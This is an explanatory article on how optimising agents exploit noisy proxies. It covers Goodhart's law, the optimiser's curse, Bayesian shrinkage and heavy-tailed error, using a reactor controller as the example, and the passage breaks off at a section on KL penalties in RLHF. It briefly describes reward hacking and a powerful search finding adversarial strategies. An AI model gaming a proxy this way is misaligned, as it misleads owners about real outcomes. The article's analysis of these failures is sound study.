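# How optimising agents exploit a proxy measure when measurement is noisy

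## A measured stand-in for the real goal

An optimising agent searches through possible actions and picks the one with the highest score. The score is usually a proxy for what the agent's owner wants. An instrument or test can measure the proxy today, while the real goal may take years to show or may be impossible to measure. A weak search does little harm because the options that score well are mostly good, but a strong search tends to find actions that score well without giving the owner what they want.

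A chemical reactor's controller might be programmed only to maximise yield, the share of the feed that an analyser at the outlet records as product. The owner wants profit over the life of the plant, a catalyst (the solid that speeds the reaction and wears out with use) that lasts until the next planned shutdown, and no accidents. Yield is related to all three. Running the reactor hotter turns more of the feed into product, but it also wears out the catalyst faster and brings the reactor closer to the point where the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it. The analyser measures the extra product but not the catalyst wear or the greater risk of overheating.

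### Goal, proxy and discrepancy

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe such situations with two functions. Each state s of the system (for the reactor, a combination of temperature, pressure and feed rate) has a true value to the owner, the goal G(s). Nobody knows G(s) well enough to act on it, so the decision-maker acts on a proxy M(s). What lies between them is the discrepancy:

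M(s) = G(s) + discrepancy(s)

Yield and catalyst wear need common units, so suppose that at a fixed feed rate one percentage point of yield is worth €50 an hour. At 340 °C the analyser shows 80%, or €4,000 an hour, and the catalyst loses €300 of its value in that hour. At 360 °C the analyser shows 84%, or €4,200, and the catalyst loses €800. If wear is the only difference between M and G, the higher temperature raises M by €200 but lowers G from €3,700 to €3,400. G falls because the gap between the two grows from €300 to €800. If wear had cost €300 at both temperatures, M would have overstated G by the same amount at each, and the controller would still have ranked them correctly.

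Optimisation pressure is how hard the agent pushes M. Manheim and Garrabrant model it as the minimum value of M that the decision-maker allows, so a higher minimum means more pressure. Pressure can also be measured by how many settings the controller tries before it keeps the best, or by how small a top fraction it keeps. The fraction also gives a bound on the harm. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes quantilization, in which the agent draws at random from the best fraction f of a set of options that its designers trust. If the average error across the trusted set is at most e, the expected overestimate among the options the agent keeps is at most e/f. In the worst case, where all the overestimation is in the options with the best scores, keeping the top 10% multiplies the average error by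 ten, and keeping the top 1% multiplies it by a hundred.

### Goodhart's sentence and Strathern's

The idea is best known as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, a British economist and former Chief Adviser to the Bank of England. He stated it in a paper on British monetary management for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the paper the next year and lists it as the first reference to the law.

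Central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they set targets for a monetary aggregate, a measure of the money in the economy. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person blog post that reads as Goodhart's own account, each country tended to choose the aggregate whose past relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation, looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust would have disturbed them anyway, but the writer found it remarkable that the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the aggregates the banks had chosen. This observation led to the claim that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The writer calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

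Some of the collapse would have happened even if nobody had changed their behaviour. A bank that picks the steadiest of several records is selecting partly for luck, which does not last. This is an instance of the optimiser's curse, in which the option with the best noisy estimate is on average worse than its estimate.

The wording that most people know came two decades later. Hoskin's *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996) opened with the claim that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern drew on him in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities. In her version, a measure that becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure". McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge academic who traced the law's wording, considers Strathern's version more succinct and more general than the original.

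Strathern's version also makes a different claim from Goodhart's. Goodhart claimed that a relationship between two quantities tends to fail under pressure. An engineer can test that by plotting yield against profit before and after the controller starts to push yield, and checking whether the correlation survives. Strathern's version is about the measure alone. It leaves out the second quantity and the pressure, and it doesn't allow for degrees of failure. Taken literally, it is false for ordinary process control, since a temperature loop makes a thermometer's reading its target and the thermometer still measures temperature well. Strathern was writing about the assessment of people, who change what they do when others assess them, and her version is more plausible there. For controllers, Goodhart's 1975 sentence is the better guide. *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart,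 2023) still quotes it unchanged.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "Goodhart effect" for when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to break down, and they distinguish four ways this can happen.

Noise alone is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. In the simplest model, the measure M equals the goal G plus a normally distributed random error. Suppose the controller tries fifty combinations of temperature and feed rate, reads the analyser once at each, and keeps the one with the highest reading. That setting is probably good, but its reading was probably also lucky, so we should expect its true yield to be lower than the reading. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure. Demski and Garrabrant are a little more hopeful. They point out that a Bayes estimate, which pulls each reading towards typical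 values in proportion to its noise, removes the expected shortfall if its assumptions describe the plant. It does not always lead to a better choice, because the readings contain no more information than before.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search leaves the region where anyone has checked the proxy. Suppose the plant's records cover 320 to 350 °C, and yield and profit rose together in that range. Somewhere above 370 °C, the catalyst grains begin to fuse and permanently lose their working surface. A controller that extrapolates from the records will raise the temperature to that point. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two cases. In the first, the model neglects terms that were small in the old range but grow outside it. In the second, the regime itself changes, so that G = M + x up to some boundary and G = M + y beyond it. In both cases, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, mild optimisation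 may not reveal the problem. For example, the reactor would show no sign of trouble as it warmed from 340 to 350 °C.

In causal Goodhart, the correlation between the proxy and the goal was real, but the agent raises the proxy without acting on whatever produced that correlation. Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain. In the plant's records, high yield accompanied high profit because a fresh catalyst raises both. The controller cannot make the catalyst fresh, but it can slow the feed. The material then stays in the reactor longer and a larger share of it converts, so yield rises while the plant makes less product per hour. The €50 per point held only at the old feed rate. Machine-learning researchers would call slowing the feed reward hacking, which means raising the proxy in ways that lower the goal or leave it unimproved.

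Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own aims. If the owner pays the shift crew a bonus for measured yield, the crew may recalibrate the analyser promptly when it drifts low and leave it alone when it drifts high. Hennessy and Goodhart work out how large such distortions get for a published scoring formula. Each person can shift the inputs to the formula at a cost, and gains from a higher predicted score. When the cost rises with the square of the shift, a person moves each input in proportion to its weight in the formula, and the prediction overshoots by the sum of the squared weights, each divided by a cost parameter. In their model the forecaster knows the costs and can undo the overshoot by lowering the formula's constant term, although people still bear the cost of manipulation that gains them nothing. A plant owner rarely knows what it costs the crew to neglect a calibration,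 so usually can't make this correction.

This may happen even with no second person in the plant. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large enough search space is bound to contain elements that implement adversarial strategies, so a powerful search may find them unaided. This is unlikely for a controller that chooses three temperatures and a flow, since four numbers cannot encode a strategy. It is a more serious concern for agents that write programs or plans.

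Demski and Garrabrant suggest that, as optimisation grows stronger, the mechanisms appear in roughly the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. This is a rule of thumb from an informal survey, not a measured result, and the order can change with the plant. For example, if a reactor is already running at 365 °C, a small further step could bring on the extremal mechanism. Whatever the order, they warn that an engineer who has dealt with noise may have met only the regressional mechanism.

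### Noise, bias and omission

A different division is more useful for repairing a proxy. The discrepancy at the reactor can contain a random error, a systematic error and the value of something the proxy leaves out, and each needs a different fix.

Measurement noise is the part of the error that varies randomly from one reading to the next, and it averages out over independent readings. If single readings have a standard deviation of σ, the mean of n independent readings has a standard deviation of σ/√n. For an analyser with a standard deviation of two percentage points (€100 an hour at the price above), averaging sixteen independent readings reduces this to half a point, or €25 an hour. Sixteen samples drawn within a minute from the same badly mixed pipe share most of their error, so their average is hardly more accurate than a single reading.

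Averaging more samples does not remove systematic error. An analyser that reads 1.5 points high will still do so on average after sixteen samples or sixteen thousand, and only a comparison with an independent standard exposes the error. An error of the same size everywhere leaves the ranking of settings unchanged, but it can still do harm at a limit. For example, a thermometer that reads 5 °C low lets the controller run 5 °C over. Errors that vary with the operating state also distort the search. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind-speed instruments that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. An optimiser that pushes towards extreme states will spend its time where an instrument is likely to be least accurate.

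The omitted quantity is catalyst wear. Improving the analyser or averaging its readings will not help, because this only makes the measurement of yield more precise, and yield was the wrong thing to maximise. Someone has to notice the missing cost and add it to the objective, or set a limit that keeps the reactor away from it. An unmodelled constraint is a cost or limit that appears in neither the agent's objective nor its list of limits. It is the hardest of these faults to find from the control room, because every reading on the screen can be correct.

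People often mistake all three for noise. Plant operators who buy a better analyser and sample more often will get steadier yield figures, and may take the steadiness as proof that the controller is doing well. In the example above, less noise would only make the controller choose 360 °C more consistently.

### The layers of industrial control

*Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), a primer from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, divides plant control into four tiers, with sensors and valves at the bottom. The regulatory loops sit above them. Most are PID controllers, which correct a variable according to its present error, the accumulated error and the rate of change. Each loop holds one variable at a set point, and *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) puts its response time at seconds. Model predictive control (MPC), one tier higher,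 uses a model of how the plant changes over time to forecast the effect of its actions, and adjusts several set points together while keeping within limits. Real-time optimisation (RTO) chooses the operating point that MPC then implements. It minimises the cost of feed and energy less the value of the products, using fresh measurements and what the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) describes as large, rigorous steady-state models of the plant.

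The danger is greater in some of these layers than in others. A PID loop set to 340 °C holds that temperature, within the thermometer's error, and does not search for a better one. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society, PID control has mainly technical benefits, and a significant economic gain usually requires advanced control that optimises the set points. The layers that produce most of the economic gain are therefore also the ones that apply optimisation pressure. The most profitable operating point is often at a limit, so engineers keep a back-off, a margin between set point and limit that allows for noise and disturbance. RTO is also vulnerable to plant-model mismatch, the difference between how the plant behaves and how the model predicts it will.

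The number of plants that run this way is less clear than textbooks suggest. According to *Supervisory control*, an undated set of lecture slides, RTO is rare, MPC is well established in refining and petrochemicals but has spread far less than people expected around 1990, and manual control is still common. In many plants, then, the optimiser pursuing yield is a human operator with a target. Machine learning could change that, since a learned model can supply the set points in place of RTO or the control moves in place of MPC.

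### What each kind of evidence can show

Several kinds of evidence help in deciding whether to trust a controller tuned to cost or yield, but none is enough alone. Theory can prove that selection on a noisy score leads to disappointment under stated assumptions, but it doesn't establish whether the errors in a particular plant meet those assumptions. Categories like Manheim and Garrabrant's describe how a proxy can fail but not how often, and most proxies in daily use are good enough. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, point to recent formal work on distinguishing cases where optimising a proxy serves the goal from cases where it does harm.

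In a simulation, the researcher defines G and can therefore compute the discrepancy between G and the proxy at every level of optimisation pressure. For the same reason, the simulation contains only the faults the researcher thought of, so it is useful for studying noise but poor for discovering omissions. Experiments with language models and learned scores run a real optimiser over a very large space of options. Researchers seldom have G itself in these experiments, so they judge the result by a better or more resource-intensive proxy, ideally a held-out measurement that played no part in choosing the option it evaluates. The mechanisms these experiments reveal may carry over to a reactor, but there is no reason to expect the magnitudes to.

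Observations of working plants include faults that nobody listed. But feed quality, prices, weather and the age of the catalyst all change while the controller runs, so a better year may have nothing to do with the controller. Goodhart's central banks had the same problem with the oil shock. A trial that switches the controller on and off on the same plant, in an order fixed beforehand, can separate its effect from most of these changes. The result applies only to that plant, the quantities the engineers measured and the length of the trial. Four weeks of switching can provide strong evidence of a gain in yield but very little evidence about a catalyst that takes two years to fail.

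## The theory of choosing among noisy measurements

The optimiser's curse affects even a proxy that omits nothing and has no systematic error. To isolate it, we can ignore catalyst wear and assume that the owner wants only true yield, which the analyser measures correctly on average. The controller picks the setting with the highest reading and reports that reading as the yield to expect.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the curse in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing about decision analysis, in which an analyst estimates the value of each alternative and recommends the one with the highest estimate. They built on Harrison and March (1984), who used the term "postdecision surprise" for the gap between the value a decision-maker gets and the value estimated. The older term "winner's curse" describes a related effect in auctions, where the winning bidder has typically overestimated the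 item's value. Many writers now use it interchangeably with "optimizer's curse". *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the error is in the estimate, not the decision. The controller may have picked the best setting available and still have overestimated its value.

### Why the winner disappoints

Let G be a setting's true value and M its reading. Call the setting with the highest reading w, and the truly best setting b. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a proof that needs only two comparisons:

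M(w) − G(w) ≥ M(w) − G(b) ≥ M(b) − G(b)

Let b be the setting with the highest true value and w the setting with the highest reading, and let the error be the reading minus the true value. The reading for w is at least as high as the reading for b, and the true value of w is no higher than that of b, so the error for w is at least as large as the error for b. Because b is fixed, its error is zero on average if the readings are unbiased. The average error for w therefore cannot be negative, and it is positive if noise ever lets a worse setting win. The proof doesn't require the noise to be normal, independent or equal across settings.

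The size of the effect does depend on such details. Suppose all the settings are equally good, so the winner is the one with the largest error. If a single error falls below x with probability F(x), the largest of n independent errors falls below x with probability F(x) to the power n, so the largest error tends to grow with n. For normal errors, Smith and Winkler put the average overstatement at 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. With ten equally good settings and an analyser whose errors have a standard deviation of two percentage points, the reading for the controller's chosen setting would be, on average, about three points higher than any setting can deliver.

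Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment because they make the best one easier to find, but they reduce it less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected an error in their simulation of three evenly spaced options. When neighbouring options are one standard deviation of noise apart, the average overstatement is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first reported. At two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21, not 0.05, even though the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time. Ben-Haim's notes still give the uncorrected figures.

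The effect is also smaller when the options share errors. In a two-option example from the 2006 paper, each estimate is too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst tends to pick it. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average overstatement disappears.

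### A worked case with sixteen settings

If the settings differ in true yield, we can measure yield in points above the average of all the settings the controller might try, and assume that true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each reading adds independent normal noise, also with variance 1, so the readings have variance 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of sixteen independent standard normal values averages 1.77, so the highest of sixteen readings averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50.

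Half the variance in the readings comes from real differences and half from noise. On average, then, half of any reading's distance from the mean is real. In general, if m is the mean of the true values,

expected G, given M = m + α(M − m), where α = variance of G / (variance of G + variance of noise)

Here α is 0.5, so the winning setting is truly worth about 1.25 points. The controller estimated about twice that, but the search was still well worth doing because a setting picked at random would be worth 0 on average.

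Averaging four independent readings at each setting cuts the noise variance to a quarter and raises α to 0.8. The winner now has a measured value of about 1.97 and a true value of about 1.58. Perfect measurement would raise the winner's true value only to 1.77. Averaging therefore improves the forecast of the winner's value far more than it improves the choice of setting.

The plant could instead spend the same 64 readings on 64 different settings. The winning setting would have a reading of about 3.31 and a true value of about 1.66, slightly higher than with sixteen settings read four times each. An owner who wants only yield would prefer the wider search, but one who has to promise deliveries to customers might prefer sixteen settings because the winner's reading would be a more accurate forecast. The advantage of the wider search depends on the settings being independent. Neighbouring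 temperatures give similar yields, so a real reactor would gain less from the extra settings. The calculations also cover only one round of selection, whereas an agent that keeps a new setting whenever it reads better than the old one favours lucky measurement errors at every step.

### When noise changes the choice

If every setting has the same normal noise, α is the same for all of them. Pulling the readings towards the mean then changes their size but not their order, so the setting with the highest reading is still the best bet. *Constructing Goodhart*, a post about formalising Goodhart's law, reaches a similar conclusion for unrelated noise of roughly constant size: "absent some much more substantive assumptions, there is no Goodhart effect". The post counts something as a Goodhart effect only if optimising the proxy gives worse results than not optimising at all. This is a stricter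 test than Manheim and Garrabrant's, which requires only that the statistical relationship breaks down.

The shape of the noise matters as well as its size. Heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare only slowly, can overturn the result. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simpler kind of error that can also do so. True values are normal with variance 1, and every reading is either ten too high or ten too low, with equal odds. A setting that reads 9 is almost certainly worth −1, because a true value of 19 is practically impossible. A setting that reads −8 is almost certainly worth 2, so it is the better choice even though its reading is 17 points lower. A controller that picks the highest reading finds the best of the settings whose readings were too high and ignores the other half.

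Unequal noise is a more common problem in a plant, where a controller may have weeks of data at one temperature and only an hour's at another. Suppose that ten well-studied settings have a true yield of 85% and a noise standard deviation of 1 point, while ten hardly tested ones have a true yield of 84% and a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest reading averages 86.5% in the first group and 87.1% in the second, so the highest reading overall comes from the worse group more often than not. With only two settings in each group, the averages are 85.6% and 85.1%, and the highest reading usually comes from the better group. Searching more settings therefore lowers the average true yield of the chosen setting, even without any bias, omission or extreme error, because it gives the noisier group more chances to produce a lucky reading.

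### Bayesian shrinkage

Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate with what they call "disciplined skepticism". *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes their procedure, in which the analyst uses Bayes' rule to combine the estimates with prior estimates of value before ranking the options. For normally distributed values and noise, this is the formula above with a separate α for each option.

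For example, before taking any readings, an engineer might start with a prior for the yield of each reactor setting, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 2 points. Setting A then reads 92%, with a noise standard deviation of 1 point, and setting B reads 94%, with a noise standard deviation of 4 points. The prior variance is 4 and the noise variances are 1 and 16, so α is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 for A and 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2 for B. A's reading is 2 points above the prior mean, so its estimated yield is 90 + 0.8 × 2 = 91.6%. B's reading is 4 points above, so its estimated yield is 90 + 0.2 × 4 = 90.8%. A is the better choice, and B would need a reading above 98% to have the higher estimate.

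Under these assumptions, B has a higher true yield than A about one time in three, so it might be worth taking more readings at B before the controller commits.

Shrinkage removes the expected disappointment because a shrunk estimate is the average true value over all the cases that would have produced the same reading. The controller chooses using only the readings, so its choice adds no information about the true values beyond what the estimates already include. If the prior and the noise model are right, the chosen option's true value equals its shrunk estimate on average, however many options the controller compared.

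Smith and Winkler say Bayes' rule solves the problem only if the analyst understands the uncertainty in both the estimates and the true values. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions for this uncertainty would come from. Demski and Garrabrant add that Bayes estimates are often too hard to compute, and that they can be trusted only if the prior includes the way the world really is.

Small errors in the engineer's assumptions can change which setting is the better choice. With everything else as before, B becomes better if the true prior mean is above 91.3% instead of 90%, if the settings' true standard deviation is above 3.7 points, or if B's noise is below 2.4. An engineer could easily get any of these wrong by that much.

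A wrong noise figure can also leave part of the curse in place even when it doesn't affect the choice. Suppose the noise variance in the sixteen-setting example is 3, but the engineer believes it is 1. The winner's reading averages 3.53. The engineer halves it and forecasts 1.77 on average, but the winner's true value averages 0.88.

The plant can try to learn the prior from its own readings. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of how to evaluate the winner of a randomised experiment, tests one such method, empirical Bayes. It pulls the estimate for every option towards the average of all of them, and estimates the spread of true values by subtracting the noise from the spread of the readings. This works best with many options drawn from a common distribution. With few options, the estimate of the spread is noisy, and the method can underrate an option that really is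 far better than the rest.

The formula can do badly with only two settings, as A and B show. The squared difference between their readings is 4, but their noise variances add up to 17. Since noise alone could explain the difference, the formula sets the spread to zero and gives both settings an estimate of 93%. The engineer is left with a tie and a forecast higher than either estimate from the correct prior.

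Ben-Haim offers an alternative that needs no prior. The owner sets a minimum acceptable yield, and the engineer picks the setting whose reading can be wrong by the most standard deviations without the yield falling below that minimum. For a minimum of 90%, A can be wrong by two of its standard deviations and B by only one of its own, so the engineer picks A. For a minimum of 92%, A has no margin, so the engineer picks B. The method is useful if the owner really has such a minimum, but it doesn't estimate the yield to expect.

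### Three definitions of the winner's curse

Berman and colleagues point out that writers on the winner's curse have been measuring different things. They distinguish three quantities:

- the selective winner's curse, which is the winner's estimate minus the winner's true value;
- the global winner's curse, which is the winner's estimate minus the true value of the best option;
- regret, which is the true value of the best option minus the winner's true value.

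The selective curse is therefore the sum of the global curse and regret. The averages for the sixteen-setting example are below, in points of yield, each rounded separately.

| | One reading per setting | Four readings per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's reading | 2.50 | 1.97 |
| Winner's true value | 1.25 | 1.58 |
| Best setting's true value | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Selective winner's curse | 1.25 | 0.39 |
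| Global winner's curse | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Regret | 0.52 | 0.19 |

An owner who needs to forecast production should care about the selective curse, which is the error in the forecast for the setting the plant will use. Regret matters for the choice itself, and it depends only on which setting the controller picks, so correcting the forecast afterwards does not reduce it.

Berman and colleagues use the global curse for tests in which a new option has to beat a well-tuned default. They argue that the default and the truly best option stay the same whichever option wins, so the winner's estimated margin over the default differs only by a constant from its estimated distance from the best. This helps when comparing estimation methods. But a plant that switches settings gets the true yield of the setting it picked, not of the best one, so an owner deciding whether the switch will pay for itself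 also needs the selective curse.

The distinction matters because a correction that improves one quantity can make another worse. Sample splitting uses half the readings to pick the winning setting and the other half to estimate its value. The estimate is unbiased because the second half is held out from the choice, but the controller then chooses with only half the data. Suppose two settings differ by one point of yield, and the plant has sixteen independent readings at each, with a standard deviation of two points. By Berman and colleagues' formula, a controller that uses all the readings picks the worse setting 8% of the time, with an expected regret of 0.08 points. Splitting raises these figures to 16% and 0.16 points. At €50 an hour for each point, the extra regret costs the owner about €4 an hour. If readings are cheap, the controller would do better to choose with all the data and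 then take new readings at the winning setting.

Berman and colleagues also compared the corrections in simulations with two options, running each condition 20,000 times. When the options were equal or close, cross-fitting, which repeats the split with the halves exchanged and averages the two estimates, did best at removing selective bias. When the means differed by at least 0.8 standard deviations of a single outcome, selection was reliable enough that the uncorrected average did best. They also recommended using the uncorrected average to choose between options wherever there was any regret to avoid. But in these main simulations, the two options had the same noise and equal numbers of observations. Shrinkage cannot improve the choice under those conditions, so the result doesn't support choosing B over A in the example above.

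### Choosing gains that can be confirmed

All these corrections help to estimate an option's value, but the option chosen may still be poor. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, propose changing how the choice is made. They study policies, which are rules that assign an action to each case, such as a temperature to each batch of feed. A policy that looks excellent in a model's predictions often shows no convincing gain when tested on separate data, so they choose the policy with that test in mind.

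The test uses records in which the old policy chose each action with a known probability. It weights each record by the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action, divided by the old policy's. If operators had chosen between 340 and 350 °C by tossing a coin, a new policy of always running at 350 °C would double the weight of the 350 °C records and discard the rest. The z-score is the estimated gain divided by its standard error, and by convention a z-score above about 2 counts as statistically significant. A policy very different from the old one discards much of the data, which tends to make its gain hard to confirm. Bastani and colleagues calculate the set of policies that offer the best trade-offs between expected gain and expected z-score, and let the decision-maker choose among them.

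Suppose the coin-tossing operators have processed twenty batches of each of two feeds. The first feed yields two points more at 350 °C than at 340 °C, with a noise standard deviation of 2. The second yields one point more, with a noise standard deviation of 4. Suppose also that the evaluator uses accurate predictions to remove the explainable differences in yield, as the method allows. Running every batch at 350 °C would then gain an average of 0.75 points over tossing a coin, with a standard error of 0.50 and an expected z-score of 1.5. The policy with the highest expected z-score always uses 350 °C for the first feed, but uses it with a probability of only 56% for the second. This policy gains 0.53 points on average, but its standard error is 0.23, so its expected z-score is 2.3. Its chance of passing the test is almost two in three, compared with one in three for running every batch at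 350 °C.

The example follows a general pattern that Bastani and colleagues prove. The policy that is easiest to confirm shifts probability towards the better action wherever the expected gain is positive, and shifts it further where the gain is large and the outcomes vary little. Raising the expected gain above that policy's level lowers the expected z-score. They also find that, under somewhat artificial conditions, the z-score of the policy that maximises expected gain can fall towards zero as the number of cases grows.

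In the example, the owner gives up 0.22 points of expected yield for a better chance of using old records to prove a gain. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be. It may be sensible if a change of policy is expensive or hard to reverse. If the plant can easily try the bolder policy for a month, new data could settle the question without giving up that yield.

The method's main strength is that it evaluates the policy on held-out records, not with the model used to choose it. A bad model may lead to a useless policy, but the held-out records will then tend to show no significant gain. Model-based evaluation lacks this protection. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that a misspecified model can produce large estimated gains where none exist.

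However, few plants have suitable records, because operators do not choose temperatures at random. They may have chosen 350 °C mainly when the catalyst was fresh, and the weighted records would then make a gain from the catalyst look like a gain from the temperature. Even with randomised records, a policy could pass with a high z-score and still lose money through catalyst wear that nobody recorded.

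## The theory of rare large errors

With normal noise of equal size at every setting, the setting with the highest reading remains the best guess however many settings the controller tries. That result depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. A normal error exceeds six standard deviations about once in a billion readings. An analyser that occasionally draws calibration gas instead of the reactor's product will make errors of that size far more often. Whether optimising the proxy harder helps, stops helping or does harm depends largely on the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal, and on how it compares with the tail of the goal.

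### Why the tail matters

An optimiser might estimate the hourly profit of each reactor setting and accept those above a threshold. Suppose the true profit is €3,900 an hour at one setting and €3,500 at another. At a threshold of €4,000, the better setting passes if its estimate is more than €100 too high, and the worse one passes if its estimate is more than €500 too high. At a threshold of €4,500, the estimates must be more than €600 and €1,000 too high, respectively.

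The table shows how many times more likely the better setting is to pass under three kinds of error. The normal error has a standard deviation of €100. The exponential error averages €100, and its chance of exceeding a given size falls by a factor of 2.7 for each €100 added to that size. The power-law error exceeds €x with probability (100/x)³ for any x above 100, so errors twice as large are only eight times rarer.

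| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4,000 | 550,000 | 55 | 125 |
| €4,500 | 130 trillion | 55 | 4.6 |
| €13,500 | about 10¹⁷⁰ | 55 | 1.1 |

With normal error, a stricter threshold makes a pass stronger evidence of real profit. With exponential error, the strength of the evidence stays the same. With power-law error, it gets weaker, because at €13,500 both settings need an error of nearly €10,000 to pass, and the real difference of €400 between them barely changes their chances. An optimiser that only ranks estimates would choose a setting estimated at €13,500, even though an engineer would suspect the instruments.

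### From useful to useless to harmful

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved theorems about this pattern in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. For most of the paper, they assume that the discrepancy between the proxy M and the goal G is independent of G. The optimiser keeps only the fraction f of options with the highest M, and they study the correlation between M and G among those options. They call the effect weak Goodhart if the correlation is near zero, so that increasing M further is useless, and strong Goodhart if it is negative, so that increasing M further does harm.

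The size of the error enters through ε, the standard deviation of the discrepancy divided by that of the goal. Across all options, the correlation between M and G is

ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²)

so a correlation of 0.9 means an ε of 0.48, and a correlation of 0.99 means an ε of 0.14.

When both the goal and the error are normal, the correlation among the kept options falls to zero, but very slowly, roughly as 1/(ε√(2 ln(1/f))). If the overall correlation is 0.9, it is still 0.54 within the top 1% and 0.36 within the top one in a million. It falls because the kept options' readings are so close together that noise explains most of the remaining differences. Stricter selection still raises the average true value of the kept options, which is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean for the top 1% and 4.5 for the top one in a million.

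For exponential error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a goal spread evenly over a fixed range. Suppose true profits are spread evenly between €3,000 and €4,000 and the error averages €100. Settings with measured profits above €4,000 then make up 10% of the total, and their true profits average €3,900. The average is the same for the top 0.1% and the top one in a million. Within each of these groups, the correlation between measured and true profit is exactly zero. The average true profit stops rising before it reaches the best possible value, and when ε is small the shortfall is proportional to ε.

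With power-law error, the average true profit can rise and then fall as selection gets stricter. For the same even spread of profits and the power-law error from the table, the correlation across all settings is 0.96, which most engineers would consider excellent. The average true profit peaks at about €3,924 when the optimiser keeps the best 7% or 8% of settings. It falls to €3,750 for the top one in 560 and to €3,524 for roughly the top one in a million, barely above the €3,500 average for a setting picked at random.

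The correlation turns negative because large power-law errors tend to overshoot. Those that exceed x average 1.5x. A €3,900 setting needs an error above €600 to pass a threshold of €4,500, so when it passes, its error averages €900 and its estimate averages €4,800. A €3,500 setting needs an error above €1,000, so when it passes, its error averages €1,500 and its estimate averages €5,000. Among the settings that pass, the worse one therefore tends to have the higher estimate.

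If the error is independent of the goal, selecting on the proxy does no worse, on average, than choosing at random. This is because a better setting needs a smaller error to pass any threshold, so it is at least as likely to pass as a worse one. Too much selection pressure can still erase everything that milder selection gained.

### A rule of thumb and its limits

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that heavy-tailed error starts to cause trouble when f, the fraction of options kept, is about as small as ε. By that rule, an optimiser should keep at least the top 49% of options when the correlation is 0.9, and at least the top 14% when it is 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. For normal error, they regard selection as safe while f is above roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), which is 12% at a correlation of 0.9 and about two in a hundred billion at 0.99. Selecting more strictly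 than this does little harm when error is normal, because the goal keeps rising even as the correlation fades.

The rule for heavy tails is only a rough warning. In the profit example ε is 0.3, so an optimiser following the rule would keep at least 30% of the settings, but the best fraction was 7% or 8%. The theorems show that the danger point moves in proportion to ε, and the constant of proportionality depends on the distributions.

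The rule also assumes that the goal has a limited range. If the goal has a power-law tail too, a few options are far better than the rest, and a very high reading may well come from one of them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation between the reading and the goal among the top scorers approaches 1 if the goal's tail is heavier than the error's. The correlation turns negative if the error's tail is heavier, but this may require very strong selection. In their example, ε was 1/256, and the effect appeared only when selection reached about one option in four million. The feed and the prices limit a reactor's profit, so a plant is closer to the case of a limited goal.

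### When the worst options have the heaviest tails

All these results assume that the error has the same distribution at good and bad options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case where the distribution varies, and the damage then has no limit. In their example the goal is never above zero, and options become exponentially rarer as they get worse. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, and differs only in its tail, which is slightly heavier for worse options.

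The chance of a reading above a threshold m falls as 1/m⁴ for an option worth 0 and as 1/m³·¹ for an option worth −9. Options worth −9 are about 8,000 times rarer, but their chance of passing relative to options worth 0 grows as m⁰·⁹, so at a high enough threshold they outnumber options worth 0 among those that pass. At still higher thresholds, even worse options predominate. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the options that pass falls without limit.

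The usual calibration checks would not reveal this fault. An engineer who measured the analyser's bias and standard deviation would get the same two figures at good and bad settings. The difference is in errors so rare that a calibration may never include one.

### A penalty for leaving familiar ground

One apparent remedy is to keep the optimiser close to the way the plant already runs. Developers of language models do something similar in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model to predict people's ratings of a text. They then train the language model to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The penalty is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the old policy chooses option x with probability Q(x) and the new one chooses it with probability P(x), the divergence is

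D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

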